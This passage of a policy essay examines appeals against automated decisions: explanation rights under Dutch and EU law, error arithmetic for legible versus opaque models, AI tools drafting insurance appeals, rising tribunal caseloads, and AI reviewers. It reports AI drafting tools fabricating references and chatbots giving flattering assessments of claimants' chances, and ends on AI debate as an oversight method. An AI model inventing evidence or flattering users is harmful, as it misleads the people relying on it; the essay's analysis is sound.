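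Lawyers writing for Mondaq call this one of the strictest positions so far and think it may make lawful automated decisions with an opaque language model practically impossible. They argue that the law generally doesn't demand a perfect reconstruction. An operator can still explain what data it used, which policies and model version applied, how it validated the model and how to get a human review. Those facts would help a reviewer decide whether the operator was entitled to use the system, but they wouldn't tell a claimant why she lost. The authority planned to publish final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

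Operators can avoid the Dutch rules by giving a human a meaningful part in the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these decisions. It applies to significant decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a human takes part. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the operator for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't entitle them to a review.

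It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponed rules for high-risk systems are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But the provisions that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a claimant would probably struggle to rely on the article before December 2027.

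### What legibility costs

None of these rules requires an operator to choose a simpler model that makes more mistakes. Suppose an opaque system gets 40 of every 1,000 decisions wrong and a legible one gets 70 wrong, but people can successfully challenge only the legible system's mistakes. The legible system ends up with fewer uncorrected mistakes only if appeals correct more than 30 of its 70, or about 43%.

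This condition is demanding. For example, Dutch cities issue 3 to 5 million parking fines a year using cars with cameras that scan number plates. The Dutch authority estimates that about 500,000 of these fines are wrong, for instance because the camera can't see a disabled parking card, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AP*. Between 40% and 62% of objections succeed, but the condition concerns the share of all mistakes that are corrected. Correcting 43% of 500,000 wrong fines would take 215,000 successful objections. At those success rates, between about 350,000 and 540,000 people would have to object, and people rarely challenge decisions at anything close to that rate.

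Reviewers' own mistakes make it even harder for the legible system to outperform the opaque one. Suppose 50 of the 70 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 100 whose decisions were right. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time corrects 42.5 errors on average but introduces 15 new ones, leaving 42.5 wrong decisions in total. The legible system then does slightly worse than the opaque one, even though appeals corrected 61% of its mistakes. If checkable reasons raise the reviewer's accuracy to 95%, only 27.5 errors remain. Legibility therefore has to make reviewers more accurate, as well as give people something to appeal against.

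The condition also gets harder to meet as opaque systems improve. If the opaque system's errors fall from 40 to 10 while the legible one stays at 70, appeals have to correct 86% of the legible system's mistakes. If appeals also correct some of the opaque system's errors, the required share is even higher.

Critics can fairly object that requiring checkable reasons harms people for the sake of procedure. With 70 errors instead of 40, another 30 people in every 1,000 lose a benefit they were entitled to. Most of them will never appeal. Those who do may wait months for money they need now, yet the calculation counts their cases as fully corrected.

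Rudin would answer that the 30 extra errors often don't exist. When a legible model is as accurate as an opaque one, it is the better choice if appeals are at all useful. This reply is strong for credit scores but weak for files full of letters. It also depends on someone having built and tested the legible model, so her reporting proposal is worth adopting even for people who reject the ban.

The figure of 40 is also uncertain, because a benefits agency can usually check the system's decisions only against those of human judges, who may be less capable than the system. An operator can't justify unreadable decisions by citing accuracy it can't measure. But the legible system's figure of 70 errors would be just as uncertain.

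A better reply is to use both systems. The legible system decides, the opaque one runs in the background, and a human reviews every case where they disagree. Suppose that in 1,000 cases both are wrong in 15, only the legible system is wrong in 55, and only the opaque one is wrong in 25. They disagree in 80 cases. A reviewer who is right in 85% of those leaves 12 errors, and the 15 shared errors bring the total to 27. Alone, the legible system would make 70 errors and the opaque one 40, all before any appeals. To beat the opaque system, the reviewer needs to be right in only about 69% of the disputed cases, though these may be the hardest ones. The operator should also hide which system gave which answer, so that the reviewer doesn't just side with the stronger one, and should require the final decision to rest on grounds that people can check.

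Limiting decisions to reasons people can check suits loans and benefits, where a decision can wait a day for review and an appeal can still correct a mistake. It works much less well in emergency medicine. If a hospital has minutes to decide which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, no later appeal can correct a mistake, and the case for using the more accurate system is much stronger, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

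## AI tools that draft appeals for the people affected

Checkable reasons help only if someone checks them and objects, and hardly anyone does in American health insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed roughly 0.3% of these denials, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. Patients took only about 4% of the upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

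To appeal a health insurance decision, a patient has to understand the fine print of the policy, collect medical records and cite published studies, all on a tight deadline (HealthWell Foundation, 2026). Several companies and nonprofits now offer AI tools that do most of this.

### From denial letter to appeal

Counterforce Health, based in North Carolina, offers its tool to patients for free. Claimable charges about $50 per appeal. Fight Health Insurance is free for patients and sells a professional version to medical practices. The three tools work in much the same way.

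The patient uploads the denial letter and the plan documents. The software identifies the stated reason, such as "not medically necessary", and finds the policy terms that govern it. It then compares those terms with the patient's medical record. If the policy covers a drug only after two cheaper ones have failed, the appeal should give the dates, doses and results for both. The software also looks for supporting studies and earlier rulings. The startup Counterforce searches medical journals and data from insurance review commissions, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. A language model drafts the letter, and the patient checks and edits it.

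Counterforce copies state insurance regulators on appeals to insurers, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that Claimable sometimes also writes to executives, politicians and journalists.

One of Claimable's first cases was Stephanie Nixdorf, who had severe arthritis caused by her cancer treatment. For nine months in 2024, her insurer, Premera Blue Cross, refused to cover the drug infliximab. According to NBC News' *AI is helping patients fight insurance company denials*, Premera first said the drug wasn't medically necessary, then that it was experimental, then that the Food and Drug Administration hadn't approved it. Claimable's founders used their system to help her write a 23-page appeal, citing one of Premera's own policies that supported covering the drug. She sent it to Premera's chief executive and chief lawyer, and to several state and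 federal officials. Premera approved the drug two days later. It said it had misapplied a policy and assigned the case to the wrong kind of specialist.

By Premera's own account, anyone with the policy and the file could have found this mistake. It is hard to know how much the AI contributed, because the 23-page letter also went to the governor and the attorney general. It might have achieved nothing if she had faxed it only to the appeals department.

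### What the success rates mean

Claimable's launch statement gave an 80% success rate for its pilot. Its chief executive has since claimed 75%, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, and 80%, according to TIME (2026). IBTimes UK's *Claimable* puts the rate above 85%. Counterforce claims 70%, according to *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*, a post by its sister company CareYaya. Managed Healthcare Executive's profile of Fight Health Insurance gives no success rate.

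The companies supplied these figures themselves, and how impressive they are depends on the baseline. Claimable advertised its 80% as 1.6 times the average, which implies that half of all appeals succeed. In KFF's data, only about a third do. But in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials of prior authorisation (approval before treatment) that people appealed in 2024, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Prior Authorization Appeals Templates*. Compared with that, neither company has shown any advantage. The Medicare figure may be the fairer comparison for cases like Nixdorf's, because she sought approval in advance and KFF's figures cover only claims for care already received.

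The companies' cases are also a selected group. In April 2026, Claimable's automated service handled only 28 conditions and 90 treatments. If 80% of appeals succeeded when the insurer had broken its own policy and 20% succeeded otherwise, and a quarter of all appeals involved such a breach, 35% would succeed overall. A company with such breaches in 90% of its cases would win 74%, even if its letters were no better than those patients write themselves.

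A fair test would take people denied the same kind of treatment by the same insurer and randomly give each person the AI tool, a standard template or a human adviser. It would count everyone, including those who gave up halfway. All the letters would go to the same recipients, so that the effect of pressure from regulators wasn't mistaken for the effect of good drafting. Doctors who hadn't seen the letters would also judge which denials were wrong, because a success rate includes reversals of correct denials.

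Evaluations of drafting tools need to compare cases from the same company. In *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) analysed 176,942 complaints about bank accounts to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The company involved predicted the response far better than the subject of the complaint did. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, and Capital One generally in fewer than 15%. A drafting tool used mainly by Bank of America's customers would therefore seem very effective even if it made no difference to the outcome.

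### Independent evidence

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of AI-written insurance appeals. The closest independent evidence comes from complaints to the same bureau. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analyses 1,134,512 complaints made between 2015 and 2024 and estimates that using a language model raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

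Directly comparing people who used a model with people who didn't would have been misleading, because the users seem to have been people who would otherwise have done worse. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether people use a model but doesn't otherwise affect how the company responds. The estimate depends on that assumption and on identifying which complaints a model helped to write. An earlier version of the study, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Kim and Shin, 2023), used AI detection software to identify them. If the same gain applied to KFF's appeals, the share that succeed would rise from about 34% to 41%, which is worthwhile but far below what the companies claim.

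It isn't clear whether the gain comes from better writing or from better facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied this question for complaints decided by AI. Two language models rewrote real complaints in 36 styles, such as those of older, college-educated or poorer writers, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version.

Two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. No style did much better or worse on average, and every gap between groups was within half a percentage point. Changing relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error that cost the customer money, had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style. If insurers' systems behave similarly, a tool that asks the patient for a missing test result will help more than one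 that only improves the prose.

### Errors in the drafts

The best-documented failure of these tools is inventing evidence. In *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures* (2026), McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues had four language models write appeals for a simulated patient who had been refused a radiology procedure. The three models without internet access fabricated 80% of their references, and ChatGPT-4o, which had access, fabricated 29%. The radiologists who assessed the letters still considered them useful as templates in 73% of cases.

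Newer models do better. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 for 29 letters requesting kidney drugs, and 27 had valid references. One letter supported a drug that lowers phosphate by citing a trial of an anaemia drug. Six letters had wrong diagnosis codes, and the most common coding mistake was to record stage 3b kidney disease when the test results indicated the milder stage 3a. A patient who sends such a letter unknowingly exaggerates the illness, and the insurer can discover this by checking one test result.

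A letter can also be medically sound but incomplete. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) found no invented clinical facts in 135 letters written by three models, but the letters often lacked billing codes or didn't say how long the approval should last. An insurer can reject a request for such omissions without considering the medical argument.

In the United States, a tool may also argue from the wrong jurisdiction's law, because different laws govern health plans that look alike to the patient. State insurance laws generally don't bind plans that private employers fund themselves. If a tool cites a North Carolina insurance statute against such a plan, the insurer can dismiss the argument in one sentence, and a state regulator who receives a copy may have no power to act.

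Companies try to prevent these errors. Claimable restricts its model to a curated collection of studies, laws, policies and past appeals. Counterforce's founder, Neal Shah, claims that its tool never makes up information, according to CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. A curated collection should greatly reduce invented studies, but it can't stop a model from misreading the patient's own record. In Priest's experiment, the models had instructions to preserve every fact, but two AI auditors still found changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewritten complaints they checked.

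Patients are supposed to catch any remaining errors. *New AI-powered programs offer help to patients stymied by insurance denials* (Vollers, 2025) cites Carmel Shachar, a health law specialist at Harvard, who doubts that most patients can do this, because they aren't medical experts and an incorrect letter may look impressive. The article also describes the case of Mathew Evins. Forty-eight hours before his back surgery, his insurer refused to cover it. He appealed with his doctor's help and then with a letter from a chatbot, but both appeals failed. Sheer Health, a company that combines AI with human staff, then found a coding error in his medical records, and the insurer approved the surgery about three weeks later.

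*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which describes a dataset for automating work on appeals, notes that some reviewers give appeal letters minimal consideration, so inaccurate letters do no harm in those cases. Those reviewers will also ignore good letters.

### When the insurer has the stronger system

A drafting tool doesn't need to be as capable as the insurer's system to find a wrong code or an overlooked clause, and many denials involve problems like these. In KFF's data, lack of medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons for in-network denials. Another 25% were administrative, such as missing information or a duplicate claim, 13% concerned excluded services, and 9% concerned a missing authorisation or referral. Insurers put 36% under "other", which could include almost anything. Disputes about medical need may also be more common in prior authorisation,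 which these figures exclude.

The tool can also help patients provide facts that the insurer lacks. Joani Reisen had taken Concerta for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder for more than a decade when her insurer stopped covering it, calling it experimental. She had tried the generic version, which left her unwell and unable to run her business. She lost two appeals, then won with an 11-page letter from Counterforce, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). Her own experience with the generic is better evidence of how it affects her than an insurer's prediction of how patients respond on average, even if that prediction is accurate.

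Suppose an insurer's model, trained on millions of records, estimates that a drug has a 5% chance of helping a patient who has never taken it. Her record is complete, the codes are right, and the policy lets the insurer refuse treatments that are unlikely to work. Her drafting tool finds a real trial in which the drug helped 40% of patients, but the insurer replies that she differs from those patients in ways that matter. The trial can't show whether the 5% estimate is wrong.

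Holden Karau, the founder of Fight Health Insurance, thinks insurers that rely on private data should have to disclose it. Disclosure would help a tool that can analyse the data, but a weaker tool might miss a flaw in an estimate or confidently object to a correct one. Even if the tool found a real flaw, the reviewer would have to decide which of two expert arguments to believe. Research on opposing AI advocates addresses this problem.

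### Who gets the better tool

Free tools make appeals much more accessible. Triage Cancer's *Triage Health Appeals Navigator* offers Counterforce's technology to patients at no charge. But someone has to pay for the software, and one of Claimable's early investors told Bloomberg that selling appeals directly to patients doesn't work at scale. PYMNTS reports that Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal on behalf of patients. When a patient wins coverage for a branded drug, its manufacturer makes a sale. Nobody gains nearly as much when a patient wins ten sessions of physiotherapy, and no manufacturer has a sales reason to fund an appeal over a refused welfare benefit.

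The choice of model also affects the quality of the letter. Awan and Raza gave three models the same patient details but withheld each insurer's approval criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got full marks for 44 of its 45 letters, while GPT-4o did so for 32. The models differed most in how well they anticipated the insurer's likely objections. These scores may be too high, since a program marked the letters first and the manual check only ever raised its marks. The study didn't measure whether the better letters would have won more appeals.

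Even with the best available model, a patient would be at a disadvantage, because the insurer sees the outcome of every appeal and the patient usually sees only their own. Drafting services can reduce this gap by pooling cases. Karau says AI is good at inferring an insurer's unofficial rules from its past decisions, which no single patient could do.

### Whether insurers can adapt

An insurer that receives a thousand letters citing the same five studies has to write only one rebuttal. It can also rewrite the policy clause that the letters rely on. Neither response works against an individual fact, such as Reisen's bad reaction to the generic.

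An insurer may find it even easier to pay the few patients who appeal. Suppose it wrongly denies 100,000 claims of equal value and 1% of the patients appeal. If every appeal succeeds, the insurer pays 1,000 claims and avoids paying 99,000. It has little financial reason to change the rule that caused the denials, however good the appeal letters are. It would pay more if many more people appealed, but it could offset that by denying more claims. Managed Healthcare Executive cites a 2024 ProPublica report that EviCore, a company that reviews treatment requests for insurers, uses an algorithm that can be adjusted in ways that increase denials. EviCore said its technology speeds up approvals and helps patients get appropriate care.

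Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, expects insurers to respond to patients' AI tools with more AI, according to PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*. In the same interview, transcribed in KQED's *AI and Insurance*, she worries that insurers could use claims data to identify people who are unlikely to appeal and deny their claims. Evidence of how companies have adapted so far is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that banks paid a shrinking share of complaints between 2018 and 2026, with JPMorgan Chase going from paying in about 35–45% of cases to fewer than 15%. The researchers don't establish the cause, and the period begins more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, so the decline may not be due to banks learning to resist AI-written complaints.

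## What happens to review bodies when appeals become cheap

Tools that make appeals easier to write also increase the amount that review bodies have to read. Several tribunals and complaint bodies reported record caseloads in 2025 and 2026, and some of them blame AI. They have good evidence that people use it, but weaker evidence that those people would not have filed without it. Most of these cases don't concern decisions by AI systems, so they are evidence of how easier appeals affect reviewers regardless of who made the original decision.

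### How much of the rise is due to AI

The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. The office believes that part of the rise came from AI tools recommending the ombudsman to people who wanted help with the EU administration. Inquiries rose only from 415 to 492, which is one extra inquiry for every 16 extra complaints, compared with one for every five or six complaints in 2024. Limited staff may explain some of the difference. Chatbots probably also contribute by sending people to the wrong office, since the ombudsman has taken steps to reduce complaints outside its mandate.

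Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal that mostly hears disputes between workers and employers, makes the strongest claim that AI is increasing its caseload. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) counts 44,039 new cases in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole of the previous year, itself a record. The commission expected its workload to have grown by over 70% in three years. Its president, Adam Hatcher, said in February that "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026) reports that he later said nothing in the labour market explained the growth. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* cites his observation that the growth is in traditional types of case, which makes the commission's new powers a less likely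 explanation.

The commission also paid for research. About 40% of the applicants surveyed had used AI, and commission members saw signs of it in 50–75% of cases, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims with new Guidance* (2026). These figures measure how common AI use is, not how many people applied because of it. If the caseload grew from 100 to 170, the extra 70 cases make up 41% of the new total. AI would explain all the growth only if practically none of the 40% who used it would have applied without it, and just over half the growth if about half of them wouldn't have. Hatcher's inference is plausible, but nobody has measured what share of AI users applied only because they had AI.

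The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which handles disputes between consumers and financial firms, received a record 119,949 complaints in the year to June 2026, over 19% more than the year before. It blamed the cost of living (SMS Magazine, *AFCA complaints hit new record*, 2026) and later also poor customer support at banks (Tchetchenian, *AFCA reveals pressures behind banking and finance complaints surge*, 2026). Investment complaints rose by 56%, largely because two funds collapsed (Martin, *FBAA*), but these complaints account for only about an eighth of the total increase. AFCA's objection to AI is that it makes each complaint slower to handle. It told Capital Brief that AI-written complaints can be irrelevant or rely on law that doesn't apply in Australia, and that staff have to search them for the real issue (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints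 system*).

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service expects 228,600 complaints this financial year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and thinks both AI and the cost of living contributed, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. Two years earlier it had received 305,726, largely because of disputes over car loans and unaffordable lending, so one mass dispute can still raise complaint numbers far more than chatbots do.

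### Backlogs that grew for other reasons

In July 2026 the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* examined British tribunals that hear appeals against the state. Nearly 330,000 cases were open, more than ever before. The paper doesn't identify AI as a cause of the increase.

The institute compared asylum appeals in 2016 and 2025. About two-thirds of the upward pressure on appeals came from more people claiming asylum, and most of the rest came from the Home Office deciding claims faster. The proportion of refused applicants who appealed hardly changed. For children with special educational needs, 56% of the increase in appeals since 2016–17 came from more requests for support and 44% from families becoming more willing to appeal. AI may have contributed to that willingness in recent years, but parents win almost every appeal, so they have reason enough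 to appeal without it.

Disability benefits are the hardest case to explain if chatbots are driving up appeals. Between 2019–20 and 2025–26, applications for the main benefit, personal independence payment, rose by 9% while appeals fell by 8%. Claimants must ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal. A chatbot can draft that request in minutes, yet the share of refused claimants who asked for reconsideration fell from just over 40% to just over 30%.

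Employment tribunals have more than 500,000 open cases, but the institute doesn't analyse why. The backlog was larger in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT was released.

The institute estimates that tribunals could have stopped their backlogs growing between 2021 and 2025 with 13% more capacity for benefit appeals, 21% more for special educational needs and 35% more for immigration and asylum. The Fair Work Commission, by contrast, has to cut about 11% from its budget, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

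### Who the new appellants are

Making appeals easier to file can do harm even when a review body has enough staff. By the break-even calculation, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time (*r*) reduces errors when 20% of appealed decisions are wrong (*e*), because *e* exceeds the reviewer's 15% error rate (1 − *r*). If easier filing lowers *e* to 10%, the reviewer corrects 85 wrong decisions per 1,000 appeals but overturns 135 correct ones. Review then does more harm than good unless leaving a wrong decision in place is at least 1.6 times as bad as overturning a correct one.

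Overworked reviewers make more mistakes. Suppose 20% of 1,000 appealed decisions are wrong, and reviewers have so little time for each file that their accuracy falls to 75%. They then correct 150 wrong decisions but overturn 200 correct ones.

Hearing more appeals can reduce errors even when the share of justified appeals falls, depending on how many of the new appellants have been wronged. Suppose a body used to hear 1,000 appeals, 200 of them justified, and now hears another 1,000, of which 160 are justified. The share has fallen from 20% to 18%, but among the new appeals the reviewer corrects 136 errors and overturns 126 correct decisions, leaving 10 fewer errors overall. With this reviewer, hearing more appeals reduces errors whenever more than 15% of the new ones are justified.

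Many people with good cases probably do stay silent. Hardly any American patients appeal when insurers refuse to pay, as KFF's figures showed. In Britain, 30–40% of the people who ask for their disability benefit to be reconsidered fail and then give up, while 65% of those who go on to a tribunal win. The people who give up may well have weaker cases, but only 15% of them would need to be right for their appeals to be worth hearing. It is also encouraging that special needs appeals more than doubled as a share of requests without a noticeable fall in the success rate, although a win may change only part of a child's support plan.

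Hatcher himself calls it a win for access to justice when a dismissed worker learns within minutes that the commission exists and that there are 21 days to apply. *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) reports that a worker without a lawyer won a case at the commission in 2026 after using AI to prepare it.

Mondaq's *Use of AI criticised by FWC* describes a man who sued because ChatGPT suggested it. Australia's Fair Work Commission called his case hopeless. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) reports that a tenant in New Zealand used AI to claim $40,000 over problems including unsafe water and a broken dryer. The tenant had been wronged but had greatly overstated the claim, and the tribunal awarded $80.

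The commission's research suggests that AI brings in people with strong cases and people with weak ones. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) summarises how this happens. AI makes the process less tiring and confusing, so fewer people give up before they file. It also gives people an assessment of their chances, which may be far too flattering. Help with the forms should benefit people whether their cases are strong or weak, but exaggerated confidence mostly adds weak cases. A drafting tool that accurately warned people when they were likely to lose would bring in a larger share of strong cases.

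### Platforms, where an appeal costs a click

Online platforms already combine mass automated decisions with very cheap appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account, and they do so billions of times a year. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform online, free of charge.

By early 2026, according to the European Commission, users had contested about 165 million of these decisions, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million, or 30%. That is a great deal of recourse by the standards of any tribunal, but the totals don't show how many of the original decisions were wrong, because that also depends on how accurate the platforms' reviewers are. If reviewers are right 85% of the time, a 30% reversal rate implies that about 21% of the contested decisions were wrong. Around 30 million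 of the reversals would be corrections and nearly 20 million would be new mistakes. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, about 6 million of the reversals would be mistakes.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost but doesn't have to obey the ruling. The European Commission says that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions covered in its first transparency report. Some of those decisions were overturned by default because the platform hadn't handed over the disputed content.

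Almost nobody therefore gets an independent review, although anyone can ask for one. If even 1% of the 165 million complaints went on to these bodies, they would have 1.65 million cases and would need far more staff or a different way of deciding them.

### Shorter appeals and honest labels

The mildest response is to regulate what people file. South Africa's financial ombud now receives complaints of 150 or even 200 pages, some citing invented court cases, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* (2026). Financial firms use AI to reply. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* suggests word limits and structured forms, and advises organisations to answer only the points that matter.

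With a word limit, people still get a human reviewer and a decision on their own case, but they have less space to present it. This matters little to a driver with one receipt but a lot to a claimant whose illness has changed over six years. A sensible limit would cover the argument but not the evidence. It would also apply to the operator, whose AI can produce 200 pages just as easily.

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose it, explain how they used it and check the facts and citations themselves, without relying on another AI tool. Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara (2026) explain in *Mopping up AI Slop* that the commission can disregard documents that break these rules, order the person to pay costs or dismiss the case. Complying doesn't weaken a person's case on the merits. But someone who needed a chatbot because they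 couldn't understand the law may not be able to tell whether a real judgment supports their argument. Disclosure also won't do much to reduce the number of applications. Hall & Wilcox point out that AI has its greatest influence earlier, when people decide whether to apply at all.

Some rules target people who file repeatedly. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in Australia in June 2026 would let the commission order someone whose application it had dismissed as hopeless to get permission before filing another of the same kind. The Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend handling complaints from users who often submit plainly unfounded ones. These measures don't affect anyone else's rights, but they can't reduce the caseload when a million people each file once.

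### Triage, samples and test cases

Triage sorts appeals before a reviewer decides them. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service plans a registration stage in 2027 to check that complaints are within its scope and ready to investigate. The Fair Work Commission is considering an AI voice agent to sort calls to its helpline. Neither plan lets a machine reject an appeal because it looks weak. Allowing that would save much more work, but it would also be much riskier.

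Suppose 100 of 1,000 appeals are justified, and an AI system passes 300 to the reviewer, including 80 of the justified ones. The reviewer, still right 85% of the time, corrects 68 errors and overturns 33 correct decisions. Without triage, the same reviewer corrected 85 errors and overturned 135 correct decisions. Triage makes review useful again because it now corrects more decisions than it spoils, and the reviewer can spend more time on each appeal. However, 20 people with justified appeals never reach a human. If the triage system reads the same record in the same way as the first system, they may be the people whose problems the first system missed. Letting them add evidence and ask once more would give them some protection.

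Sampling can reveal how many such people there are. The body takes 100 of the 700 rejected appeals at random and examines them much more carefully than it could examine them all. For example, three reviewers could decide each one separately. If each is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The sample will contain about three justified appeals, and those three people will probably get their decisions changed. The other 17 gain only if the body uses what it learns to improve the triage. (Using complaints to detect faults across a whole system is a larger subject.)

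A review body can also decide a sample of appeals and apply the results to the rest. In the 1990s an American court faced 9,541 claims over torture, killings and disappearances under Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines. A court-appointed expert examined 137 claims, chosen at random, and used them to work out compensation for the others. An appeals court accepted this method in 1996. Claimants got money they might not have lived to collect through individual trials, but the amount depended partly on what had happened to other people. Sampling could work for small refunds, but it makes no sense for deciding whether a particular worker committed fraud.

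When thousands of decisions apply the same disputed rule, one test case can settle them all, and the other people affected benefit from a good argument without paying for it. The South African ruling on what counts as income settled that question for grant applicants. Test cases also suit reviewers who are less capable than the AI system, because a court can spend months on one question with experts on both sides.

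People whose appeals are put on hold for a test case have to wait, and they share the result if the case goes badly. From July 2007, British banks could put complaints about overdraft charges on hold while the courts heard a test case. In November 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for the banks on the main issue, so many customers had waited more than two years for nothing. A customer whose bank had promised in writing to cancel the charge would have had a separate, stronger argument. Bodies that use test cases need a way to hear such complaints separately.

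Test cases also depend on the decisions being alike. If a benefits system applies a written income rule, lawyers can easily find the claimants the rule affects. But if a model weighs thousands of details differently for each person, two refusals that look identical may have no reasons in common, and a ruling on one may not help the other claimant.

### When an AI system decides the appeal

Most review bodies still don't let AI decide appeals. The European Ombudsman uses AI to help summarise long documents but not to make decisions. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and bars them from relying on automation alone.

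In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who agree to have their case decided on documents alone. The system assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes final. The parties still get a reasoned ruling, and should get it sooner and for less money, but they give up a hearing, and courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award on its merits. Two building companies can reasonably accept that exchange, but it is much harder to justify if a bank puts it in the small print of every customer's contract. The human arbitrator may also simply sign what the system wrote, a risk with any approval stage.

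An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it could give a small claim as much attention as a court gives a large one. It might also follow reasoning that no human reviewer can. But it may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews, because both may have learned from the same text or past decisions, and both may rely on the same faulty record. If an operator uses one model for both jobs, the review may do little more than repeat the original decision. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share their errors even when different companies had built them.

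An accurate reviewer can be much less useful if it shares the errors of the system it reviews. Suppose 200 of 1,000 appealed decisions are wrong. An AI reviewer that overturns only 2% of the correct decisions but repeats 80% of the first system's errors fixes 40 decisions and wrongly overturns 16, a net gain of 24. The human who is right 85% of the time fixes 170 and wrongly overturns 120, a net gain of 50. If the AI repeats only half of the errors, it fixes 100 and its net gain rises to 84. In this example, the AI is the better reviewer if it catches more than a third of the first system's errors.

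Buying the second system from another company is therefore not enough to make it independent. It should decide the case before it receives the first system's answer or reasons, because a persuasive wrong argument could mislead it too. It needs evidence directly from the affected person and, where possible, from the original source, such as the employer who issued the payslip. It should apply the law or the published policy, not whatever target the operator trained the first system to predict. Someone other than the operator must choose it, pay for it and control its settings, because otherwise the operator could replace any reviewer that reversed too many decisions.

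A review body can use old appeals to test an AI reviewer's independence as well as a human reviewer's skill. To test independence, it counts how many of the first system's known mistakes the AI reviewer repeats. Once both systems are in use, humans should examine a random sample of the cases where the systems agree, as well as those where they disagree, because a mistake that both make does not show up as a disagreement. This check can catch only the mistakes that the humans are able to recognise.

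## How two opposing AI advocates could help a weaker judge

A reviewer who can't assess a whole decision may still be able to check one step if someone points to the right one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving that job to two AI systems that argue against each other before a human judge. Each system gains only by winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

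The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The board game Go shows why this might be true. A novice can't tell whether an expert's move was good, but can watch two experts play on from that position and count the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. People would judge practice debates, the systems would learn that honest answers win, and users would later get honest answers without a debate. An appeal would require an actual debate about one person's case, so applying this research to appeals is an extrapolation.

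### A refusal that rests on 6,000 pages

Imagine a benefit for people who were too ill to work on at least 180 days of the previous calendar year. An agency's AI system reads 6,000 pages of medical notes, payslips and emails about one claimant, counts 171 such days and rejects her claim. In fact, she was too ill to work on 186 days. The judge who hears her appeal has one afternoon to review the case.

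Two AI advocates have read the whole file. The defender argues for the refusal and the challenger attacks it.

1. The defender claims that she was too ill to work on at most 171 days, and the challenger disputes this.
2. The defender has to split the figure, and claims at most 90 days from January to June and at most 81 from July to December. The challenger disputes the figure for July to December.
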